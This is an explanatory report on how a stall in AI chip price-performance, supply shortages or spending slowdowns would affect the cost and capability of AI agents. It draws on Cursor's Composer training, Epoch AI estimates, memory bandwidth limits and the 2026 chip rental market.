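# How a stall in hardware progress would affect the cost and capability of AI agents

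## Where agents use compute, and three ways it can become scarce

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A coding agent, for example, might read a company's software, edit some files, run the tests, find that two fail and try again. Most such agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Building and running these models both take a great deal of calculation, which new computer chips have long made cheaper. If chips stopped doing so, developers would have to pay for further progress in some other way or wait longer for it.

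### Compute and its price

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's model GPT-4o took between 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can reach such a total by using more chips, faster chips or more time, or by keeping the chips busier. According to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 magazine article, chips in training runs did useful arithmetic 30 to 75% of the time at best and spent much of the rest waiting for data.

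Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar. A chip that is twice as fast but also twice as expensive has the same price-performance. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP to dollars by dividing the FLOP by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour in practice, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The Nvidia H800 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Suppose it manages a quarter of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million. With the full ranges that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training (15 to 35% of peak speed, $1.50 to $3 an hour), the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

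### Bots and agents

Many automated programs need far less compute than this. A bot acts within a narrow setting, such as a single game or chat service, and narrow programs often reach a point where more compute hardly helps. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little to gain since. A general agent is much further from that point, because people can always give it a longer or less familiar task.

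The border is not sharp. Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is an agent because it can work through hundreds of tool calls on one job, but Cursor trained it only on code. "It won't help you do your taxes," co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, and this narrow focus allowed the model to be smaller and cheaper.

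### One coding agent, from experiment to use

Composer is a convenient case to follow because Cursor has published a good deal about how it came about. (The product has since changed its name: SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and in November Cursor became Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports.)

Developers first use compute to test ideas, before and between the runs that produce a model. This is called experiment compute. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes an experiment on whether extra training on code would still help after the later stages that turn a language model into an agent. The researchers used a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). They trained three versions of it on small, medium and large amounts of code, then gave all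 three the same agent training. The versions that had become better at predicting code also became better agents. None of these runs produced anything Cursor could sell, but the results showed the team where to spend its money.

Cursor then began training from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a coding task several times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout.

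Rollouts make agents expensive to train because the model has to work through a whole task to get a single score. For Composer 2.5, the next version, a rollout could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of text, often a short word each), according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor says 85% of that model's compute went into Cursor's own additional training. The makers of Kimi K2.5 had presumably already used the rest.

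Each rollout also needs a working copy of some software that the agent can change and break. Someone has to set up that copy and reset it afterwards, and a count of the model's FLOP doesn't include this work. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an attempt to measure it. The Cursor Research Team built a system that manages hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines for these copies in one cluster, on ordinary processors alongside the AI chips.

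Smaller training projects also need a lot of compute. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a later Kimi model on 64 Nvidia H200 chips. One pass through about 1,700 tasks took 108 steps of 128 rollouts each, or 13,824 attempts. The coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of model training, ran on whatever compute was available and ended while the model was still improving. It used about 4,000 tasks and left about 10,000 more unused.

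The last use of compute is inference, which is running a trained model to produce output. (Rollouts also run the model, but they count as training compute because they happen inside the training run.) Cursor reports that on its own benchmark, Composer 2.5 takes 33 steps, uses 14,286 tokens and costs $0.44 per task. The company charges $0.50 per million tokens the model reads and $2.50 per million it writes, or $3 and $15 for a faster version. Even at the faster version's price, writing 14,286 tokens would cost only $0.21. A good part of the $0.44 therefore probably pays for reading, since the model has to process the task, the files and its own earlier work at every step. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of inference recurs with every task a user sets.

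How a whole company divides its compute is harder to find out. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Only 9.6% of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, according to Denain and Wu, who find similarly low shares at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%). The rest of the research and development spending went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. OpenAI's totals deserve some caution because they come from documents for investors, include a projection for the last quarter of 2024, and predate the wide use of coding agents. They also measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

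### Time horizon

Many researchers measure an agent's capability by its time horizon, a metric from the testing organization METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. For example, if an agent succeeds at half of the software repairs that take a skilled programmer an hour, and fails more often on longer jobs, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The agent may need only a few minutes, since the hour describes the difficulty of the work. At a higher success rate, such as 80%, the same agent has a shorter time horizon.

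AI agents' time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the growth in compute largely drove the growth in time horizons. If they are right, anything that slows the growth of compute will also slow improvements in agents.

### Three kinds of scarcity

The compute that a developer can use follows from a simple identity:

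compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Pilz and colleagues write the same relation as a function that converts dollars invested into a budget of operations. The relation is true by definition and predicts nothing on its own, but it helps distinguish three situations that people tend to lump together as a compute shortage.

In a price-performance stall, new chips perform no more calculations (FLOP) per dollar than old ones, so compute can grow only as fast as spending does. Asterisk wrote in 2023 that if chips stopped getting faster, models could keep growing at the same pace only with far more chips and at far higher cost.

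In a supply shortage, buyers want more chips, memory or power than suppliers can deliver. Prices rise, so a dollar buys less compute than it otherwise would, even while chips improve. A severe shortage also limits the other factor, spending, because buyers cannot spend money on chips that are not for sale.

In a spending slowdown, chips keep improving as before, but developers raise their compute budgets more slowly, perhaps because investors lose patience or revenue falls short of expectations.

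A worked example shows the differences. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The example assumes that price-performance doubles every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 in one year, which is roughly the past rate for AI chips that Pilz and colleagues cite. The last two rows of the table also use invented figures, in which chip prices double and the budget grows by only half.

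| Situation over one year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scarcity | × 3 | × 1.4 | × 4.2 |
| Price-performance stall | × 3 | × 1 | × 3 |
| Supply shortage: the same chip costs twice as much | × 3 | × 0.7 | × 2.1 |
| Spending slowdown: the budget grows by half | × 1.5 | × 1.4 | × 2.1 |

The shortage and the slowdown leave this developer with the same compute, but a shortage eases when factories and power stations catch up with demand, and a slowdown eases when funding recovers. A stall lasts until somebody finds a better way to make chips. The table also shows that while budgets are tripling, most of the growth in compute comes from spending, so a stall matters more once spending can no longer rise that fast.

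Reports of scarcity are often unclear about which kind they describe. In April 2026, Cursor said that its computing capacity was limiting its models, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). Chips may have been unavailable, or Cursor may have been unable to afford them, but neither would be evidence of a stall in hardware progress. When SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, Cursor (2026) announced that it would have access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world, so the constraint eased without any improvement in the chips.

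Whitfill and colleagues project long delays for agents from a slowdown in spending. They use OpenAI's forecast of its own compute spending and assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the published delays are not estimates for a hardware stall. Their model can also be used for a stall, since the only compute input it needs is a growth rate.

### What "less capable" and "more costly" mean

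A stall would not make existing agents less capable, because the chips that run them today will run them just as well next year. It could only make agents less capable than they would otherwise have been by a given date. In the scenario of Whitfill and colleagues, agents with a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents in 2031 would therefore be better than today's but worse than if the old trend had continued. A supply shortage can be harsher, because higher chip rents may make an existing agent too expensive for some users, though it would still work for anyone who pays.

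"More costly" is ambiguous. It may refer to the next frontier agent, which would be more capable than any built so far. Frontier agents have generally needed more compute than their predecessors. Cursor, for example, is training a successor to Composer 2.5 with ten times the total compute. Ten times the compute costs ten times as much if FLOP per dollar stays the same, but only five times as much if it doubles.

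Or it may refer to an agent as good as today's. A stall does not raise that cost, which can keep falling through algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with less compute. The way Mehta and colleagues score rollouts illustrates how a method can save compute. Their agent makes eight attempts at each task and learns from the differences between their scores. If it solves a task one time in ten and the score is pass or fail, all eight attempts get the same score 43% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from them. Mehta and colleagues therefore give partial credit, so the agent can also learn from failed attempts.

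Better chips and better methods have both made AI training cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training a program to sort images with 93% accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which the same budget buys higher performance. If chips stopped improving, only better methods would continue to drive these effects. The next frontier agent could therefore become more expensive while agents as capable as today's become cheaper.

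A stall therefore raises three questions. The first is how much more developers would pay to train and run each new generation of agents, and how much of that extra cost better software could save. The second is how many years later agents would reach a given time horizon. The third is who would be affected, since developers at the frontier have to buy ever more compute, while a small developer may need only the capabilities that frontier agents had a few years ago.

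## How fast AI chips are improving and what renting them costs

Epoch AI estimates that from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years. That is slightly faster than the two-year doubling that Pilz and colleagues cite. Yet Nvidia's AI chips cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, in some cases more than twice as much. Rents rose because chips were scarce, not because hardware progress had stalled, so rental prices alone can be a misleading measure of that progress.

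### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 chips. For each quarter, Epoch added up the computing performance of all the chips sold and divided the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured each chip's performance as its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so a chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as another does at 16 bits scores the same.

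The 49% is an average over an uneven period, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. In mid-2024, the data could have been mistaken for a stall. Nobody could be sure of a real stall until it had lasted longer than the gap between two chip generations.

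Individual chips differ a good deal more than the average suggests:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, late 2023 | 0.65 |
| Nvidia H100, early 2023 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia H100, late 2025 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell), late 2025 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell), late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2, late 2025 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e, late 2025 | 5.88 |

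The last two rows make Amazon's and Google's chips look better against Nvidia's than they should. Amazon and Google design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit.

Cost-effectiveness has also improved by about 49% a year over a longer period. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective after nine years. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, but this comparison shows no sign of a slowdown.

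Raw speed has grown more slowly than this, at the equivalent of 35% a year, according to Rahman (2024) in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

These are peak speeds, and the per-dollar figures count only the purchase price. The computing an owner gets per dollar also depends on how busy the software keeps the chip, how many years it stays in service and what it costs to run.

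Electricity is a small part of that cost. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion a year, while the electricity to run it all year would cost about $700 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. More efficient chips therefore save the owner little money directly. They matter far more where power is scarce, because a data centre with a fixed grid connection can do more calculation only if its chips do more per watt.

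### Where the gains come from

For decades, chipmakers made chips faster mainly by shrinking transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, so that more would fit. Asterisk described two limits to this in 2023. The first is heat. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and once that energy is as small as the energy of randomly moving molecules, the transistor turns on and off by itself. One estimate puts the limit for the gate, the part that controls the current, at 4 to 5 nanometres, which the industry may reach by 2030. The second limit is the ultraviolet light used to print circuits, which cannot print details much finer than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's planning body, expected that method to reach its limit around 2029. Other materials could push back the first limit, and a team at Tsinghua University says it has made a 0.34-nanometre transistor,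 though a chip needs billions of them.

Shrinking transistors may have stopped making them cheaper. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen to about its 2005 level, according to figures reproduced in Asterisk. This is one firm's estimate, and chipmakers keep most of these costs private. If the estimate is even roughly right, cheaper transistors cannot explain a 37-fold gain since 2016, and designers must have got much more arithmetic out of each transistor.

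They have done this partly by using shorter numbers. An 8-bit number takes half as much memory as a 16-bit number, and the circuit that multiplies two of them is smaller, so more fit on a chip. New number formats have appeared since 2016, as Adrian (2025) notes in *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance*, a summary of Epoch AI's research. How much progress a chart shows depends on how it treats these formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves this gain out because it tracks speed only at 32 bits, and Epoch AI's measure cancels most of it. Numbers can also only get so short. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings. Two more would reach a single bit, but models tend to lose accuracy well before that.

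Specialised design probably accounts for much of the rest. Training and running a model consist largely of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a chip that uses most of its area for this wastes fewer transistors on other tasks. Google's third-generation TPU, a chip for AI only, was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100, despite being made with an older manufacturing process. Specialisation might bring up to ten times more speed, according to Asterisk. But once nearly all of a chip does matrix arithmetic, further specialisation can add little speed.

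Chipmakers can also stack circuits in layers. Two-layer processors, on sale since 2021, can fit 40% more transistors into the same area, and Asterisk projected that stacking and better packaging (joining several pieces of silicon into one unit) would raise density at least tenfold by 2030. Stacking has no fixed limit in principle, but the inner layers overheat and each layer adds to the manufacturing cost, so it raises performance per chip more readily than performance per dollar.

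None of these methods had visibly stopped producing gains by the end of 2025. The limits that Asterisk describes could cause a stall around 2030. Lower-precision numbers and specialised circuits have produced much of the recent improvement, but they are unlikely to make up for an end to transistor shrinking for long.

### The memory wall

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Its memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch per second. Over the 20 years to 2023, the arithmetic speed of hardware grew 90,000-fold, or about 77% a year, while the peak bandwidth of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, grew only 30-fold, or about 19% a year. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall, because faster arithmetic doesn't help when a chip is waiting for data.

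Asterisk used this gap to forecast growth in training compute. It considered a model that takes six months to train on chips that do useful arithmetic 60% of the time, which leaves about two and a half months for moving data. It assumed that developers would let the time spent moving data double at most, and that bandwidth would keep growing at its old rate. Training compute could then grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, whereas the trend at the time pointed to 631-fold growth by 2030. Asterisk wrote that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 in this scenario.

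OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but this is weak evidence against the forecast because a company can give that name to a model of any size. The growth of data centres also counts against the forecast. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, it grew about ninefold by June 2026. Some of this capacity serves users rather than training models, but companies would have had little reason to build such sites if memory had kept them from using more than three times the compute of 2023.

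The forecast was wrong mainly because it treated bandwidth as shared across a whole cluster of chips. Each AI chip has its own memory, so a developer who buys twice as many chips also gets twice the total bandwidth. (The chips must still exchange results, which becomes harder as their number grows.) The forecast also extrapolated from the past improvement of ordinary DRAM, while AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and has many more connections to the processor. Programmers have also found ways to fetch data less often. One such method, FlashAttention, tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model. Asterisk had itself mentioned HBM and FlashAttention as reasons the forecast might not hold.

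Memory bandwidth matters even more for running agents than for training them, because a model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Epoch AI finds that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. This is the opposite of what we would expect if memory bandwidth were becoming a tighter constraint, though better software may explain part of the difference between the two growth rates.

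For now, the memory wall is more a cost than a barrier. In 2023, the most advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cost $120 per gigabyte, while ordinary DRAM cost about $3, and heat made it hard to stack more than 12 layers. Chipmakers can keep overcoming the memory wall if they can buy enough HBM, but in 2026 many couldn't get enough.

### Rents in 2026

Many developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. There is no official price, so they rely on data firms such as Silicon Data, Ornn and SemiAnalysis. Silicon Data's index for the H100 fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025). In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported a forecast by the software company Cast AI that prices would drop sharply over the coming quarters. The H100's price did fall to just under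 $2 by the start of 2026, but by August it was nearly $3 again, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Silicon Data's figures. That was about the same price as two years earlier, although the chip was by then four years old.

Ornn's data show increases for every generation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the following changes, which Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports:

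| Nvidia chip | Generation | Change in hourly rent, January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere (2020) | up, by an unstated amount |
| H100 | Hopper | up 35% |
| H200 | Hopper | up 160% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell, for workstations | up about 65% |
| B200 | Blackwell | up 120% |

Rental prices have risen, but the size of the increase is less clear. By May, Ornn's figures showed the H100's price up 63% in a single month, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. In October the price was only 35% above its January level, so much of that jump must have reversed. The firms also report different prices for the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put the B200 at $3.68 an hour in the first half of the year, while Silicon Data put it at $5.50 to $5.80 in August. SemiAnalysis mixes hourly rentals with longer contracts, which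 may explain some of the difference.

Many large customers pay far less than the hourly rates. Cape Fear Advisors found that a megawatt of capacity rented for about $40 million a year on commitments of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year on five-year commitments. The date of a contract may matter as much as its length. In April, Silicon Data (2026) found that new long contracts were hardly cheaper than hourly rental and sometimes more expensive, and UDN notes that customers who had fixed their price in the previous two years were paying less than the current rate. The 2026 price increases therefore mostly affected developers who had to find chips that year.

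### Why rents can rise while chips improve

Suppose a new chip does twice as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $4 an hour. Nobody will pay more than $2 an hour for the old chip, since the new one does the same work for $2. Better chips normally push rents down this way, but only if customers can get them. If the new chip is sold out, a company whose agents earn it $6 an hour on the old chip may pay $5 an hour to rent the old one. The new chip has still made computation cheaper to produce, but the benefit goes to whoever owns the chips.

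Demand has outrun supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* puts the growth in demand at six- to tenfold a year. Agents are one reason, because they take many steps per task. Better chips can also add to demand. UDN refers to the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper to use.

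Suppliers could not respond quickly. In July, the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reported that top-end chips and HBM were sold out through 2026. Semafor had already named memory shortages as a cause of rising chip rental prices. This shortage is separate from the memory wall, which concerns how fast memory delivers data. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia said power, grid connections and chip factories were also in short supply.

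### The market turns

The chip rental market loosened in November. One executive said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, according to a report by the technology publication The Information, relayed in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

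In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups had rented too much capacity and were quietly trying to rent it out to others. One of them was a well-known company with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*.

It is hard to tell how significant this is. World Journal also cites a TechCrunch article of 3 December, in which the main price indices look fairly stable. The brokers may therefore have seen poorly allocated chips more than a lack of demand. But those indices draw mostly on smaller, specialised cloud companies, so they are a weaker guide to prices at the giants that dominate the market. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. If the price had stayed at its October level until 8 November, it was still about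 twice as high after the fall as in January. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that only small deployments (roughly 5,000 chips or fewer) were getting cheaper and that some tightly connected clusters cost more than before, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has chips to rent out, so he is not a neutral source. New Street Research, an analysis firm, also doubted that prices were collapsing. It told clients that SpaceX had only brought small customers' prices closer to what large ones already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

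On either reading, supply and demand caused rental prices to rise and then partly fall within a year, while chips kept improving.

### Longer lives and lower margins

If chips did stop improving, two things would soften the effect. First, chips would stay useful for longer. Owners normally retire a chip well before it breaks, once a new chip can do the same work for less than the old one costs in power and space. Without better chips, they would not have that reason to replace working ones.

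Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023. To recover that over four years, the owner needs $7,500 a year, or $0.86 for every hour of the year. Over eight years, the owner needs $3,750 a year, or $0.43 an hour. Financing reduces the saving. If the owner borrows the money at 10% and repays it in equal yearly amounts, the payments are about $9,460 a year over four years and $5,620 over eight, so the yearly cost falls by 41% instead of half. The saving also depends on the chip staying in use for all eight years. The investor Michael Burry has accused large cloud companies of lengthening the official lives of their chips to make their profits look better, and a longer write-off saves nothing if the company still scraps the chip after four years.

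The rental market offers some evidence that chips can last. A100s, which date from 2020, rented for more in October 2026 than in January, and every model that Andreessen Horowitz tracked rented for 9 to 143% more than it would have if chips lost their value steadily over six years. But the chip shortage inflated those rents. RenewEconomy expects supply to catch up around 2028 and rents for older chips to then fall towards the cost of running them. That forecast assumes that better chips will keep arriving and undercutting older ones, which would not happen in a stall.

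The second cushion against a stall is profit, because sellers could cut prices even if chips stopped improving. Epoch AI calls Nvidia's margin relatively high, and Nvidia can defend it partly because each new generation leaves its competitors behind again. In a stall, competitors would have time to catch up, and buyers could use rival offers to bargain for lower prices. If competition halved the price of the $30,000 chip, buyers would get twice the performance per dollar from the same technology. Price-performance might therefore keep improving for some years after chip technology stalled. Companies that rent out chips also have margins that competition could reduce. New Street Research thinks SpaceX could keep a gross margin of 40 to 50% on this business in the long run. A provider whose margin fell from 50% to 25% would charge $1.33 instead of $2 for every dollar of direct cost, a third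 less.

Both effects would lower costs, but each works only once. A chip that sells for $15,000 and lasts eight years costs its owner $1,875 a year before interest, a quarter of the original $7,500. At the recent pace of progress, chips would improve fourfold in about three and a half years, so even under these generous assumptions, the savings would postpone the effects of a stall by only that long. In a shortage, renters might not see the savings at all, because owners could keep charging whatever customers would pay.

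## The cost of training an agent when chips stop getting cheaper

Training budgets were growing much faster than chips were improving before anyone built agents from language models. The clearest early cases were bots that played games. AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017 by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go without studying any human games. OpenAI Five played the team game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II. All three learned largely by playing against versions of themselves, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of these games. Epoch AI notes that most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into simulating them. Language-model agents now learn in a similar way, by attempting tasks over and over.

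### What the game bots cost

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He based this on two figures. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at the price Google charged the public for its chips, though Carey guessed that Google itself paid about a tenth of that.

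AlphaStar's training compute is harder to estimate because its developer didn't publish it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, multiplied 12 agents by 44 days, 32 processor boards per agent and a third of each board's peak speed, and got 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter noted that this confused chips with boards, and corrected the total to 6 × 10^22. An earlier estimate was 2.4 × 10^24, 40 times the corrected total, because it assumed that 600 agents had each trained for two full weeks.

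### The debate over "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, from the image-recognition program AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. It had doubled every 3.4 months (OpenAI first reported 3.5). Had compute followed Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold. Compute growth had roughly followed that rule before 2012, according to a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also titled *AI and Compute*. OpenAI thought the new trend was a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time.

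Carey estimated how long anyone could pay for the growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. From $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion in five to six years. The larger sum was 1% of US GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Even if better hardware had made compute another 1,000 times cheaper, the growth could have continued for only three or four more years.

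On Carey's figures, a stall in price-performance would have made little difference to how soon the largest experiment cost $20 billion. With no improvement in price-performance, it would have reached that cost after 3.2 years, 6 to 17 months sooner than he projected. Even while chips are getting cheaper, tenfold annual growth in compute has to come almost entirely from higher spending.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. People already knew roughly what AI systems could do in 2018. If those systems had taken much more compute than people thought, then a given amount of compute had produced less progress, and such fast growth in compute was also less likely to last. He pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually worry when research spending rises quickly but results don't.

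*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, replied that this depends on how well we can judge what AI systems can do. If our impressions are vague, learning how much compute the systems used might be a reason to think they were more capable than they looked. The post accepted Garfinkel's other point, that the growth would soon have to stop, and agreed with Carey that higher spending was driving it more than better hardware was.

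The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI had published it. The 2021 forum post found that compute in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Epoch AI estimates that compute at the frontier has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or 3.3-fold if DeepMind's Go programs, which were unusually large for their time, are included. This growth has been fairly steady. At fourfold growth a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, the largest run would have reached 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 earlier that year. On the 3.5-month trend, the largest run by then would have been about 3,000 times bigger than GPT-4's.

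Carey had described his dates as upper limits, and the trend stopped long before anyone reached his spending ceilings. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters. Garfinkel was right that the growth was unsustainable, but he also expected AI progress to slow soon afterwards. The time horizons of agents kept growing exponentially from 2019 to 2025, even though compute was growing much more slowly than before.

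### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI has split the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, which it puts at 4.17-fold a year, into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | × 1.41 | 27% |
| More chips | × 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | × 1.53 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 instead of 4.17 because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some models. Developers have also kept their chips busier, by perhaps 10% each year, but Epoch AI has data on this for only 22 models and leaves it out.

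The table lists chip speed, not price-performance, so it doesn't show training costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates these for 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Each estimate includes the value the chips lost during the final training run, plus electricity. By this measure, costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 cost $40 million, although buying the hardware for it would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on rental prices grow at about the same rate but are twice as high on average.

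At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Costs were on track for that in 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The effect of a stall follows from a simple relation:

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

Suppose a developer wants the compute used in its largest training run to grow fivefold a year. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, spending on that run has to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In a stall, spending has to grow fivefold. If the largest run costs $100 million today, the largest run in three years will use 125 times the compute. It will cost about $4.6 billion if chips keep improving and $12.5 billion, or 2.7 times as much, if they don't. After five years, the stall would make the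 largest run 5.4 times as expensive.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1.4-fold annual improvement. If price-performance would otherwise have improved by 49% a year, as it recently has for AI chips, the three-year factor is 3.3. The historical gain in training may have been larger still, because compute grew 4.17-fold a year while costs grew 2.4-fold, so compute per dollar seems to have grown about 1.7-fold a year. Shorter number formats and less idle time on chips could explain why this is higher than the chip trend, but the compute and cost growth rates cover different years and models. If the 1.7-fold rate is right, the three-year factor is nearly five.

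Few companies could raise their spending fast enough to make up for chips no longer getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a stall, even fourfold growth in spending would be too slow to sustain fivefold growth in training compute, unless Anthropic moved compute to training from other uses.

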